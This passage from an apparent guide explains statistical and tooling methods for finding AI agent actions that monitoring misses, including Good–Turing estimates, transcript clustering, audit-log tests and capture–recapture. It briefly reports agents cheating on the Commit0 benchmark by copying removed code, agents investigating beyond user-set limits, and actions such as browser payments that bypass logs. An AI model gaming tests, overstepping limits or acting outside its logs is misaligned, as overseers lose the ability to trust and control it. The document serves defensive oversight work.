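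The office has far less data than a fuzzer produces, and six is a small number. Chance could easily have made it three or nine, which would change the 45% to 26% or 59%. A formal guarantee is weaker still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any set of type frequencies, provided that the observations are independent:

error ≤ 1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*n*)

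Here *n* is the number of observations and γ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 10,000 calls and a 5% risk, the error could be as large as 5.1 percentage points, about 85 times the estimate itself. Reducing that limit to 0.1 points would take about 26 million calls. The 0.06% is therefore a reasonable guess, but the company shouldn't promise it to an auditor.

The standard formula also assumes that each observation has exactly one type, but a single shell command can both read a customer file and send it elsewhere. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure, even when one session contains several kinds. The bound stays valid however often someone checks it, so a company could check it every morning.

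### How many types there may be

A second formula, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the total number of types. The statistician Anne Chao published it in 1984. It uses the types seen twice as well as those seen once:

total types ≥ types seen + (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice)

For the office agent, this is 25 + 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 31, so there are probably at least six types the company hasn't seen. If there are exactly six and together they make up 0.06% of calls, each occurs about once in 10,000 calls, or once a month. A formula Böhme uses to extrapolate discoveries predicts that about four of the six would appear in the next 10,000 calls.

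The bound is an estimate, and it is shaky because it relies on so few rare types. If only two types had occurred exactly twice, rather than three, the bound would be 34. Neither formula shows which types are missing or how much harm they could do. A missing type could be anything from renaming a folder to deleting the customer database.

Both results also depend on how finely the company sorts its calls. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the two formulas to text that language models produce. Its method can count two wordings of the same thing as separate types, which inflates the number seen once and makes the estimate too high. Forcing new actions into old rows has the opposite effect. If the office sorted its calls by the rows on its original form, every row would have many entries. No type would be seen just once, so the estimated chance of a new type would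 be zero, even with 40 payments among the messages.

Sorting errors matter most among the rare types. If the software gave six common calls six different wrong labels, each used only once, the estimate would double. Checking the rare types by hand takes little time, because the six types seen once and the three seen twice make up only 12 calls, and these are among the calls most worth reading. Neither formula can estimate actions that never reached the log. Estimating those requires a second record.

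### When the estimates break down

Böhme's method assumes that the frequencies of the types don't change much during data collection. Adding a tool breaks that assumption. If the company had calculated the 0.06% just before it connected the payment tool, the estimate would have been badly wrong a month later. Payments alone made up 0.4% of the calls, nearly seven times the estimate for all unseen types together.

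The counts must therefore restart from zero whenever a tool is added. This includes the counts for the old tools, because the agent may use its email tool differently once it can also pay invoices. The estimate will be high at first, which is reasonable because the company knows little about how the agent behaves with the new tool. If 5 of the first 200 calls after the restart are the only ones of their type, the estimated chance that the next call is of a new type is 2.5%. An agent whose tools change every few weeks may never make enough calls between restarts for a precise estimate. The agent can also gain new access without anyone noticing, such as when an accountant saves a password in the browser, and then nobody knows to restart the counts.

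Repetition causes a different error. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that if each observation tends to repeat the one before, the Good–Turing estimate can stay too low no matter how much data there is. For example, an agent signing its first contract may make five calls of the same type in a row, so that type doesn't count as seen once even though it appeared in only one task.

Counting by task avoids much of this problem. Suppose the 10,000 calls came from 500 tasks, and ten types each appeared in only one task. The next task should then add 10 ÷ 500 = 0.02 new types on average, so the next 50 tasks, or about 1,000 calls, should add one, compared with the estimate of only 0.6 from counting by call.

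Researchers haven't settled how far to trust such methods, even in software testing. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, note that the assumptions may not hold for real programs and that testers rarely know the true total. Their published plan is to try 12 estimators on artificial programs with known answers and on 32 real ones. For the real programs, they will check whether the estimated total changes when they group the data into longer or shorter periods, which it shouldn't. The office could run the same check by estimating its total number of types from data grouped by call, by task and by day. If the estimates differed widely, such as 31, 45 and 80, it should rely on none of them.

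### Coverage over many actions

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, uses a simple formula to argue that monitoring is inadequate for agents. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions goes uncovered is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, concludes that every action should have to pass through a single approval point built into the system.

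The formula uses the share of actions that the monitor covers, which may differ greatly from the share of possible routes it covers. For example, the office form fitted half of the agent's tools but 92% of its calls. The formula also assumes that the actions are independent, and the answer changes greatly if they aren't. Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks of 100 actions each, and the monitor doesn't cover 100 of the 10,000 actions. Coverage is 99% in every row of this table.

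| Where the 100 uncovered actions fall | Tasks with at least one |
|---|---|
| One in each task | 100% |
| Scattered at random | 63% |
| In 20 bursts of five, scattered at random | 18% |
| All in one task | 1% |

A real agent's actions are not independent of each other. Dar analysed 10,515 runs in which four AI models judged whether reported security flaws were real. When the current step was unknown, the uncertainty about an agent's next step was about 4.2 bits, equivalent to guessing among 18 equally likely options. Knowing the current step reduced it to 3.3 bits, or about ten options. This doesn't prove that uncovered actions come in bursts, but they probably do when a new tool serves only one kind of task. For example, the office agent might make all 40 payments in four weekly invoice runs.

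McCann is right that a small gap per action can become a large one per task, but the 63% figure assumes that uncovered actions occur independently, so the true figure could differ. For past work, a company that keeps its logs can count the tasks that included an uncovered action instead of using the formula. The earlier figure of 45% for new types in 1,000 calls also assumes independence. If new types arrive in bursts, the chance of encountering one is lower for the same share of calls, although that share may be an underestimate.

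### Tests for a changed mix

A company can also test whether the mix of actions has changed from one period to the next. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes using the chi-squared statistic, calculated from how often an agent calls each tool. For each category in each period, the company squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected if the mix had not changed, then divides by the expected count. The statistic is the sum of the results.

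Suppose the office agent made 6,000 reads, 3,000 changes to records and 1,000 messages last month. This month it makes 5,960 reads and 40 payments, and the other counts stay the same. If payments have their own category, the expected count is 20 payments in each month, but the actual counts are 0 last month and 40 this month.

| Treatment of this month's payments | Chi-squared | Threshold for an alarm |
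|---|---|---|
| 40 payments in their own category | 40.1 | 7.8 |
| 40 payments filed as messages | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| 4 payments in their own category | 4.0 | 7.8 |

The thresholds are the usual ones, which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. The first result is far above its threshold. The second shows that the test is only as good as the sorting, since 40 extra messages among 1,000 look like ordinary variation. Counts by tool name would avoid this error, because software records the name, but they wouldn't reveal a payment made through the browser. The third shows that the test can miss a new type that is still rare, so someone should also look at every type when it first appears.

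The test can also raise false alarms. It counts each call as separate evidence, so if the agent made every call twice in a row, the statistic would double even though the company had learned nothing new. Ordinary changes in work, such as a rush of invoices at the end of the year, also change the mix of calls. Comparing several normal months first would show how much the statistic normally varies.

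*Agent Drift* suggests similar measures for the order of calls and the values of their parameters. Measuring parameter values could reveal that the agent had begun emailing addresses outside the company, which the number of emails would not show. But the paper combines 12 measures into one index, which could hide a sharp change in any one of them.

Other tests need no categories. A kernel two-sample test compares embeddings of the calls' text and estimates whether the two sets of calls come from the same source. According to *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), the drawback is that such a test produces a single number. A manager would learn that March's calls differed from February's but not which calls to read.

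### Grouping transcripts by content

To find out what has changed, a company can use software to group the agent's transcripts without preset categories. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) did this for conversations with Claude. A model summarises each conversation, software groups summaries with similar meanings, and the model then gives each group a title. The estimated computing cost for 100,000 conversations was $48.81.

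Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination between accounts did. A reviewer reading one conversation at a time could have approved them all. Anthropic also used Clio after giving Claude control of a computer in October 2024, because it did not expect to foresee every risk of the new ability.

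The groups also revealed errors in Anthropic's fixed safety checks. The checks flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. These comparisons use another model's rating of each conversation as the correct answer, so the exact rates are uncertain.

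Later tools, such as Taxi, group similar agent behavior. Dar describes five problems that Taxi's users found in working systems. In one, a search tool mishandled valid search patterns and reported "no matches". The agents often finished the task by other methods, so neither an error nor a failed task drew attention to the fault. The fault became obvious only when Taxi grouped the similar empty searches. In another case, agents kept investigating things outside the limits the user had set. These are anecdotes from Taxi's own users, and Dar doesn't report how many groups they read without finding anything.

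Zhong and colleagues compare two or more sets of runs and direct a reviewer to actions that are unusually common in one of them. They found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the testers have removed. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the organisers fixed the flaw, one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from a score of 50% to 18.8%. Fixed checks can easily miss this kind of cheating. When the researchers showed an AI judge a similar action from another test, the judge classified it as routine until they gave it a report describing the trick.

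The office could use the same method to compare the months before and after it connected a tool. In three tests, a reviewer following the suggested order reached the first confirmed problem within about four actions, 6 to 23 times sooner than by reading at random. But the method needs a suitable comparison, because if the agent had been making payments through the browser in both months, those payments wouldn't stand out.

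### How often grouping goes wrong

Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers had generated those conversations from known topics, so the result is weak evidence of how often Clio misses something nobody expected.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. Its software labels what happens in each run, merges the labels into categories, and stops when further runs add almost no new ones. For three sets of tasks, the researchers compared the software's categories with lists that experts had made from the same runs. The software recovered 73% to 91% of the experts' categories, so it missed 9% to 27%.

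In the other direction, 60% to 89% of the software's categories matched one of the experts'. Some of the rest describe behaviour that the experts' lists didn't cover, so not all of them are mistakes. In one, the agent did nothing when it should have acted, while the nearest categories on the list assumed that it had tried. In another, the agent announced a new plan and never carried it out. An AI model judged the matches, which adds some uncertainty to all these figures.

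Missing steps are especially hard to find because they leave no text to group. *Insights Generator* (2026) instructs its model to work out what an agent would have written if it had done the step, search for that text, and compare the runs that contain it with those that don't. For the office agent, this could mean searching for signs that it compared each invoice with an order before paying.

A more basic limit is that these tools can miss rare actions. Clio finds patterns across many conversations and can't be relied on to find a single case of extreme misuse. Zhong and colleagues likewise warn that behaviour in only one run may not form a visible group. Both tools would probably miss the six types of action that the office agent performed only once each, so someone still has to read those calls individually.

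Groups also go out of date. Taxi normally sorts new steps into the groups it already has, and Dar warns that old groups can distort the view of new data. The company should rebuild the groups from time to time, and always after adding a tool.

Once a person has confirmed a new kind of problem, adding it to the fixed checks doesn't always improve them. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several AI monitors and measured how much cheating each caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-4.1 improved from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it focused on the examples and missed other kinds of cheating. A company that adds payments to its monitor's instructions should check that the monitor still catches everything it caught before.

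## Checking the log with test actions and a second record

Good–Turing and the grouping tools work from the log, so they can't find an action that never reached it. If the logging software loses one payment in ten, the other nine look exactly as they would in a complete log. To look for such losses, the company can have the agent perform test actions and check whether they are recorded and reviewed. It can also compare the log with another system's record of the same actions.

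### Why an intact log may be incomplete

Suppose the office agent's log for March lists three emails to outside addresses, all approved by a manager. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may also have sent a fourth that nobody approved and that the log omitted. Someone who reads only the log can't tell which happened. Zhao (2026) uses this argument in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* to prove that an agent's own records can never confirm a claim such as "a person approves every external email". One unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete.

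Software can sign each log entry and include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later edits break the chain, but the chain stays intact when an action is never logged. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

Ordinary settings can also cause log records to be lost. According to *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), a SANS guide for security analysts, records of Copilot activity disappear from a company's monitoring without warning if nobody has subscribed to a particular feed.

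### Four missing events in Copilot Studio

Microsoft publishes a list of the events that Copilot Studio sends to the Microsoft 365 audit log. The list covers changes that people make to an agent, such as publishing it or editing its settings. Collection is on by default, and customers can't turn it off. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog noticed that some of these changes had left no record.

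Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of the audit log. The researchers created a new agent, changed its sign-in settings, changed the settings for App Insights (a service that can log the agent's conversations), published the agent and shared it. After 30 minutes, the audit log had only two kinds of Copilot Studio event, one for creating the agent and a general one for calls to the platform. The researchers waited 24 hours in case the others were late, but no more arrived. Four documented event types were missing, one for each action after the agent's creation, including the change to its logging settings.

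| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Datadog identifies the gaps |
| 2 September | Datadog reports them to Microsoft |
| 15 September | Microsoft confirms that it can reproduce the fault |
| 5 October | Microsoft has fixed all four event types by this date |
| 15 October | Datadog confirms the fix |
| 13 November | Datadog reports that two of the four are missing again |
| 16 December | Microsoft says another fix is due by 15 January |
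| 16 January 2026 | Datadog finds that one of the two now appears sometimes |
| 2 March | Microsoft says its engineers can't reproduce the fault |

The two unreliable events were those for sign-in settings and App Insights. They still appeared only occasionally or not at all when Datadog published its account on 10 March.

The original finding is solid because Microsoft reproduced it and rated it "Important". The later finding rests only on tests by Datadog, which sells software for monitoring these logs. But two careful teams can easily get different results if a fault is intermittent.

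Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied that the event was being logged as intended and corrected the documentation. A failed test can therefore mean that the list of expected records is wrong.

### Test actions for the office agent

The office can test its own agent in the same way, with at least one test action for each action type. Someone should write down the expected result before each test, because otherwise it is easy to accept any result as correct. The table uses the six effects from the office's revised form.

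| Effect | Test action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | Open a dummy customer file | Log entry with the file's name |
| Changes internal records | Edit a dummy supplier's phone number | Log entry with the supplier and the change |
| Sends information outside | Email a test mailbox outside the company | Log entry with the recipient, and a check of the recipient and content |
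| Moves up to €1,000 | Pay €1 into the company's second account | Log entry with the amount, and a later check against an invoice |
| Moves more than €1,000 | Try to pay €1,001 into the same account | Approval request before the money moves |
| Deletes data or gives access | Delete a dummy file | Approval request, then a log entry |

The agent should perform these actions with its normal tools and login. If it can also pay through the browser, that route needs its own test. Each place where the agent runs also needs a separate test, because a test on a laptop would not have revealed that Claude Cowork's cloud sessions were sending nothing.

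Each test needs a unique marker, such as an odd payment reference, so that nobody confuses it with real work. In *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, Bertram (2026) recommends using such a marker and noting the time when testing Microsoft's records of AI prompts. A tester who checks the log too early can mistake a late record for a missing one, and Bertram quotes Microsoft's advice to wait at least a day for the data to appear.

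The tester also has to read the record, because it may describe the wrong action. In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a post on Microsoft's user forum, sachinajjaplar (2026) reports changing an agent's sign-in settings and finding an event for a changed icon. This is one user's test, but checking only that a record had arrived would have missed the error. Counting records is also unreliable, since Microsoft notes that one action can trigger several events.

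The company should repeat the tests after every release of the agent, its tools or the logging software. It may not hear about changes to a service that another company runs, so it should also run the tests on a schedule. A customer who tested Copilot Studio only once, in mid-October 2025, would have found all four events in the log and might not have noticed when logging failed for two of them a month later.

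### How many tests are enough

If a log records an event only half of the time, a single test misses the fault half of the time. Five tests all miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). In general, if the log loses a share *q* of events, independently of one another, the chance that *k* tests all pass is

(1 − *q*)ᵏ

| Share of events lost | Chance that one test misses the fault | Chance that five tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
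|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 299 |

One test is enough for an event that the log never records, like the four in August 2025. Five tests are reasonable for an erratic fault, as the later one seems to have been. Testing each of the office's six effects five times takes 30 test actions, which somebody could run in a morning.

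Spreading the test actions over several days would be better, because the formula assumes that losses are independent. If a program that forwards records stops for a minute, the log misses every action in that minute, so five tests run in quick succession will probably all pass or all fail.

Test actions are impractical for detecting small losses. Finding out whether the log loses 1% of payments, for example, would take 299 dummy payments. The tests also cover only the actions that someone thought to list. Comparing the log with a second record can reveal both small losses and forgotten actions, because it uses the agent's real work.

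### Choosing a second record

Auditors have long compared a company's books with outside sources. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 500 Audit Evidence* (2011), New Zealand's version of an international auditing standard, notes that information from an independent source may give an auditor more confidence in evidence the company produced itself. Many systems that an agent uses already keep records that can be compared with the agent's log.

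| Agent's action | Possible second record |
|---|---|
| Payment | Bank statement |
| Email | Delivery log of the mail gateway |
| Change to internal records | The database's own log |
| Upload from the shell or browser | Network log |
| Call to an AI model | The provider's bill |

Suppose the agent's log shows 40 payments in a month and the bank statement shows 43. The agent may have made the other three through the browser, or the accountant may have made them, since both use the same bank login. Zhao describes a similar invented case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails with attachments and the agent's log shows three. People could use the same account, so the gateway's record doesn't show who sent the fourth. Giving the agent its own logins removes this doubt.

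The comparison should run in both directions. A payment in the log but not on the statement may have failed after the agent reported success, or the bank may not have processed it yet. Zhao advises naming a second record for every class of important action and routinely comparing it with the log.

General-purpose tools need a second record made through the operating system. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that ordinary agent logs contain only the tool calls that the agent's software reports. If the agent schedules a script to run overnight, the operating system starts it later and the agent's log has no entry for what the script does. Their tool uses the operating system to record programs, files and network connections, then traces them back to the exchange with the model that led to them. It slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. The team hasn't yet measured how often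 the tool links an action to the wrong exchange or misses a link.

### Estimating what both records missed

Comparing two incomplete records can also give an estimate of how many actions are missing from both. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, and later catches a second group. If 90% of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about 90% of the population.

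For an agent, the estimate of the total number of actions is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

where *n*₁ is the number of actions in the agent's log, *n*₂ is the number in the second record and *m* is the number in both. Suppose the log has 900 actions, the second record has 800, and 720 appear in both. The log therefore contains 720 of the 800, or 90%. If it caught the same share of all actions, its 900 entries are 90% of the total, so *N* is 1,000.

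| | In the second record | Not in the second record |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | 720 | 180 |
| Not in the log | 80 | 20 (estimated) |

The two records together contain 980 different actions, which leaves 20 in neither. The company can look up the 80 actions that appear only in the second record and find out what went wrong. It knows nothing about the other 20 except their approximate number.

With small counts the formula tends to be inaccurate, and if no action appears in both records it requires dividing by zero. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give a corrected version by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

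*N* = (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

This also gives 1,000 for the office. The matching uncertainty formula gives a 95% range of about 990 to 1,010, so 10 to 30 actions would be in neither record. That range accounts only for chance and assumes that the method suits the data.

### Missing tuberculosis reports in Poland

Epidemiologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported. In *Inventory study on completeness of tuberculosis case notifications in Poland in 2018*, Domaszewska, Korzeniewska-Kosela and colleagues (2024) matched patients in two sets of reports by name, address and national identity number. Doctors had reported 4,075 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis to the national register, and laboratories had separately reported their positive tests.

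The 2018 register lacked 534 of the laboratories' patients, but 456 of them were in the register for 2017 or 2019 because some reports had arrived late. The other 78 were missing from the register. After the researchers also matched the register's patients with laboratory records from the neighbouring years, 3,789 patients were in both sources and 286 were only in the register.

The plain formula gives 4,159 patients in total, including about six who appear in neither source. Domaszewska and colleagues used a fitted statistical model, which gave 4,176 and implied that the register had missed 2.4% of patients. If they had compared only the 2018 records, the plain formula would have given about 4,690 patients and implied that the register had missed 13%. The World Health Organization expects a good register to contain at least 90% of cases, so late paperwork alone could have made this one appear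 to fail.

Hospital admissions gave a higher figure for missing reports, 5.1%. Those data had faults, such as patients counted twice, and the researchers excluded three of the 16 regions. All the figures leave out people with undiagnosed tuberculosis, since they appear in no source.

An office that compares its log with a bank statement will face the same problem with dates. A payment the agent makes on 31 March may reach the statement on 2 April. The office should therefore search a few days either side of the month before calling a payment missing.

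### Records that miss the same actions

Capture–recapture assumes that the two records are independent, meaning that an action missing from one is as likely as any other action to be missing from the second. If the same actions tend to be missing from both, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If actions missing from one tend to appear in the other, the estimate is too high.

Suppose the agent's log and a monitoring program both use the tool list that the company approved in January. The agent performs 1,000 actions with those tools, and the log and the program both record them as in the example above. It also performs 100 actions with a tool added in March, which neither record includes. The formula still estimates 1,000 actions in total and 20 in neither record, but the true numbers are 1,100 and 120. More data about the old tools won't correct the estimate, because it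 contains no information about the new tool.

The second record must be made independently of the log to reveal missing entries. If a dashboard copies its entries from the agent's log, all of its *n*₂ entries are in the log too, so *m* equals *n*₂ and the formula gives *N* = *n*₁. The log then appears complete however much it has lost. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows a related problem in studies of drug use, where standard methods can be seriously wrong if one service refers people directly to another and so puts them on both lists.

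Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture–recapture on AI agents. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run, while the researcher stopped and restarted the software that forwarded the logs. The agents' side and the receiving side each kept a log, and a third record showed the system's final state and any messages sent.

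The end-state record missed about 40% of actions because later changes had overwritten or undone them. The two logs missed only 19% and 30%. Yet the 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs when the method used the end-state record, and in only 10 when it used the two logs alone. The estimates from the logs alone were on average 54 actions too low. The logs had lost many of the same actions in the same interruptions, while the end-state record missed actions for an unrelated reason. For the office, an incomplete bank statement may be more useful than a second detailed log that passes through the same collector.

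The 97% success rate (269 successes) leaves out 23 of the 300 planned runs, which Theodoro set aside for technical faults, mostly late calls. If all 23 count as failures, the rate falls to 90%, and the test no longer clearly meets the 90% target set in advance.

In other experiments, Theodoro removed records artificially to find out when the method fails. These are the shares of trials in which the 95% range contained the true number.

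| Condition | Range contained the true number |
|---|---|
| Records lost one at a time, at random | 95% |
| A script with many actions has only one log entry | 76% |
| Logs lose 12 consecutive actions at once | 56% |
| Records matched by what the action did, without a shared ID | 40% |
| Logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end-state record can't show | 19% |

The results came from different sets of tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. More importantly, the estimate itself contained no reliable warning sign, so a company has to judge from the design of its systems whether the records are independent. It should also give each action an ID that appears in both records. Theodoro points out that if one trusted counter numbers every action, the last number is the total, so no estimate is needed. But the counter misses any action that bypasses it, as a payment through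 the browser might.

Doerfler and colleagues describe making the two records independent by choosing at random which tasks the second one covers. The office could pick one task in ten by lottery and record everything the agent's computer does during those tasks. If the recordings show 10 actions missing from the log, about 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 are probably missing in all. Adding the 900 in the log gives an estimated total of 1,000. This method works however uneven the log is, but it is less precise. Chance alone could put the number missing anywhere from about 40 to 160, and the range would be wider if the missing actions came from only a few tasks. The recording also has to capture every action in the chosen tasks, and it would miss any email that the agent delegated to another company's agent.
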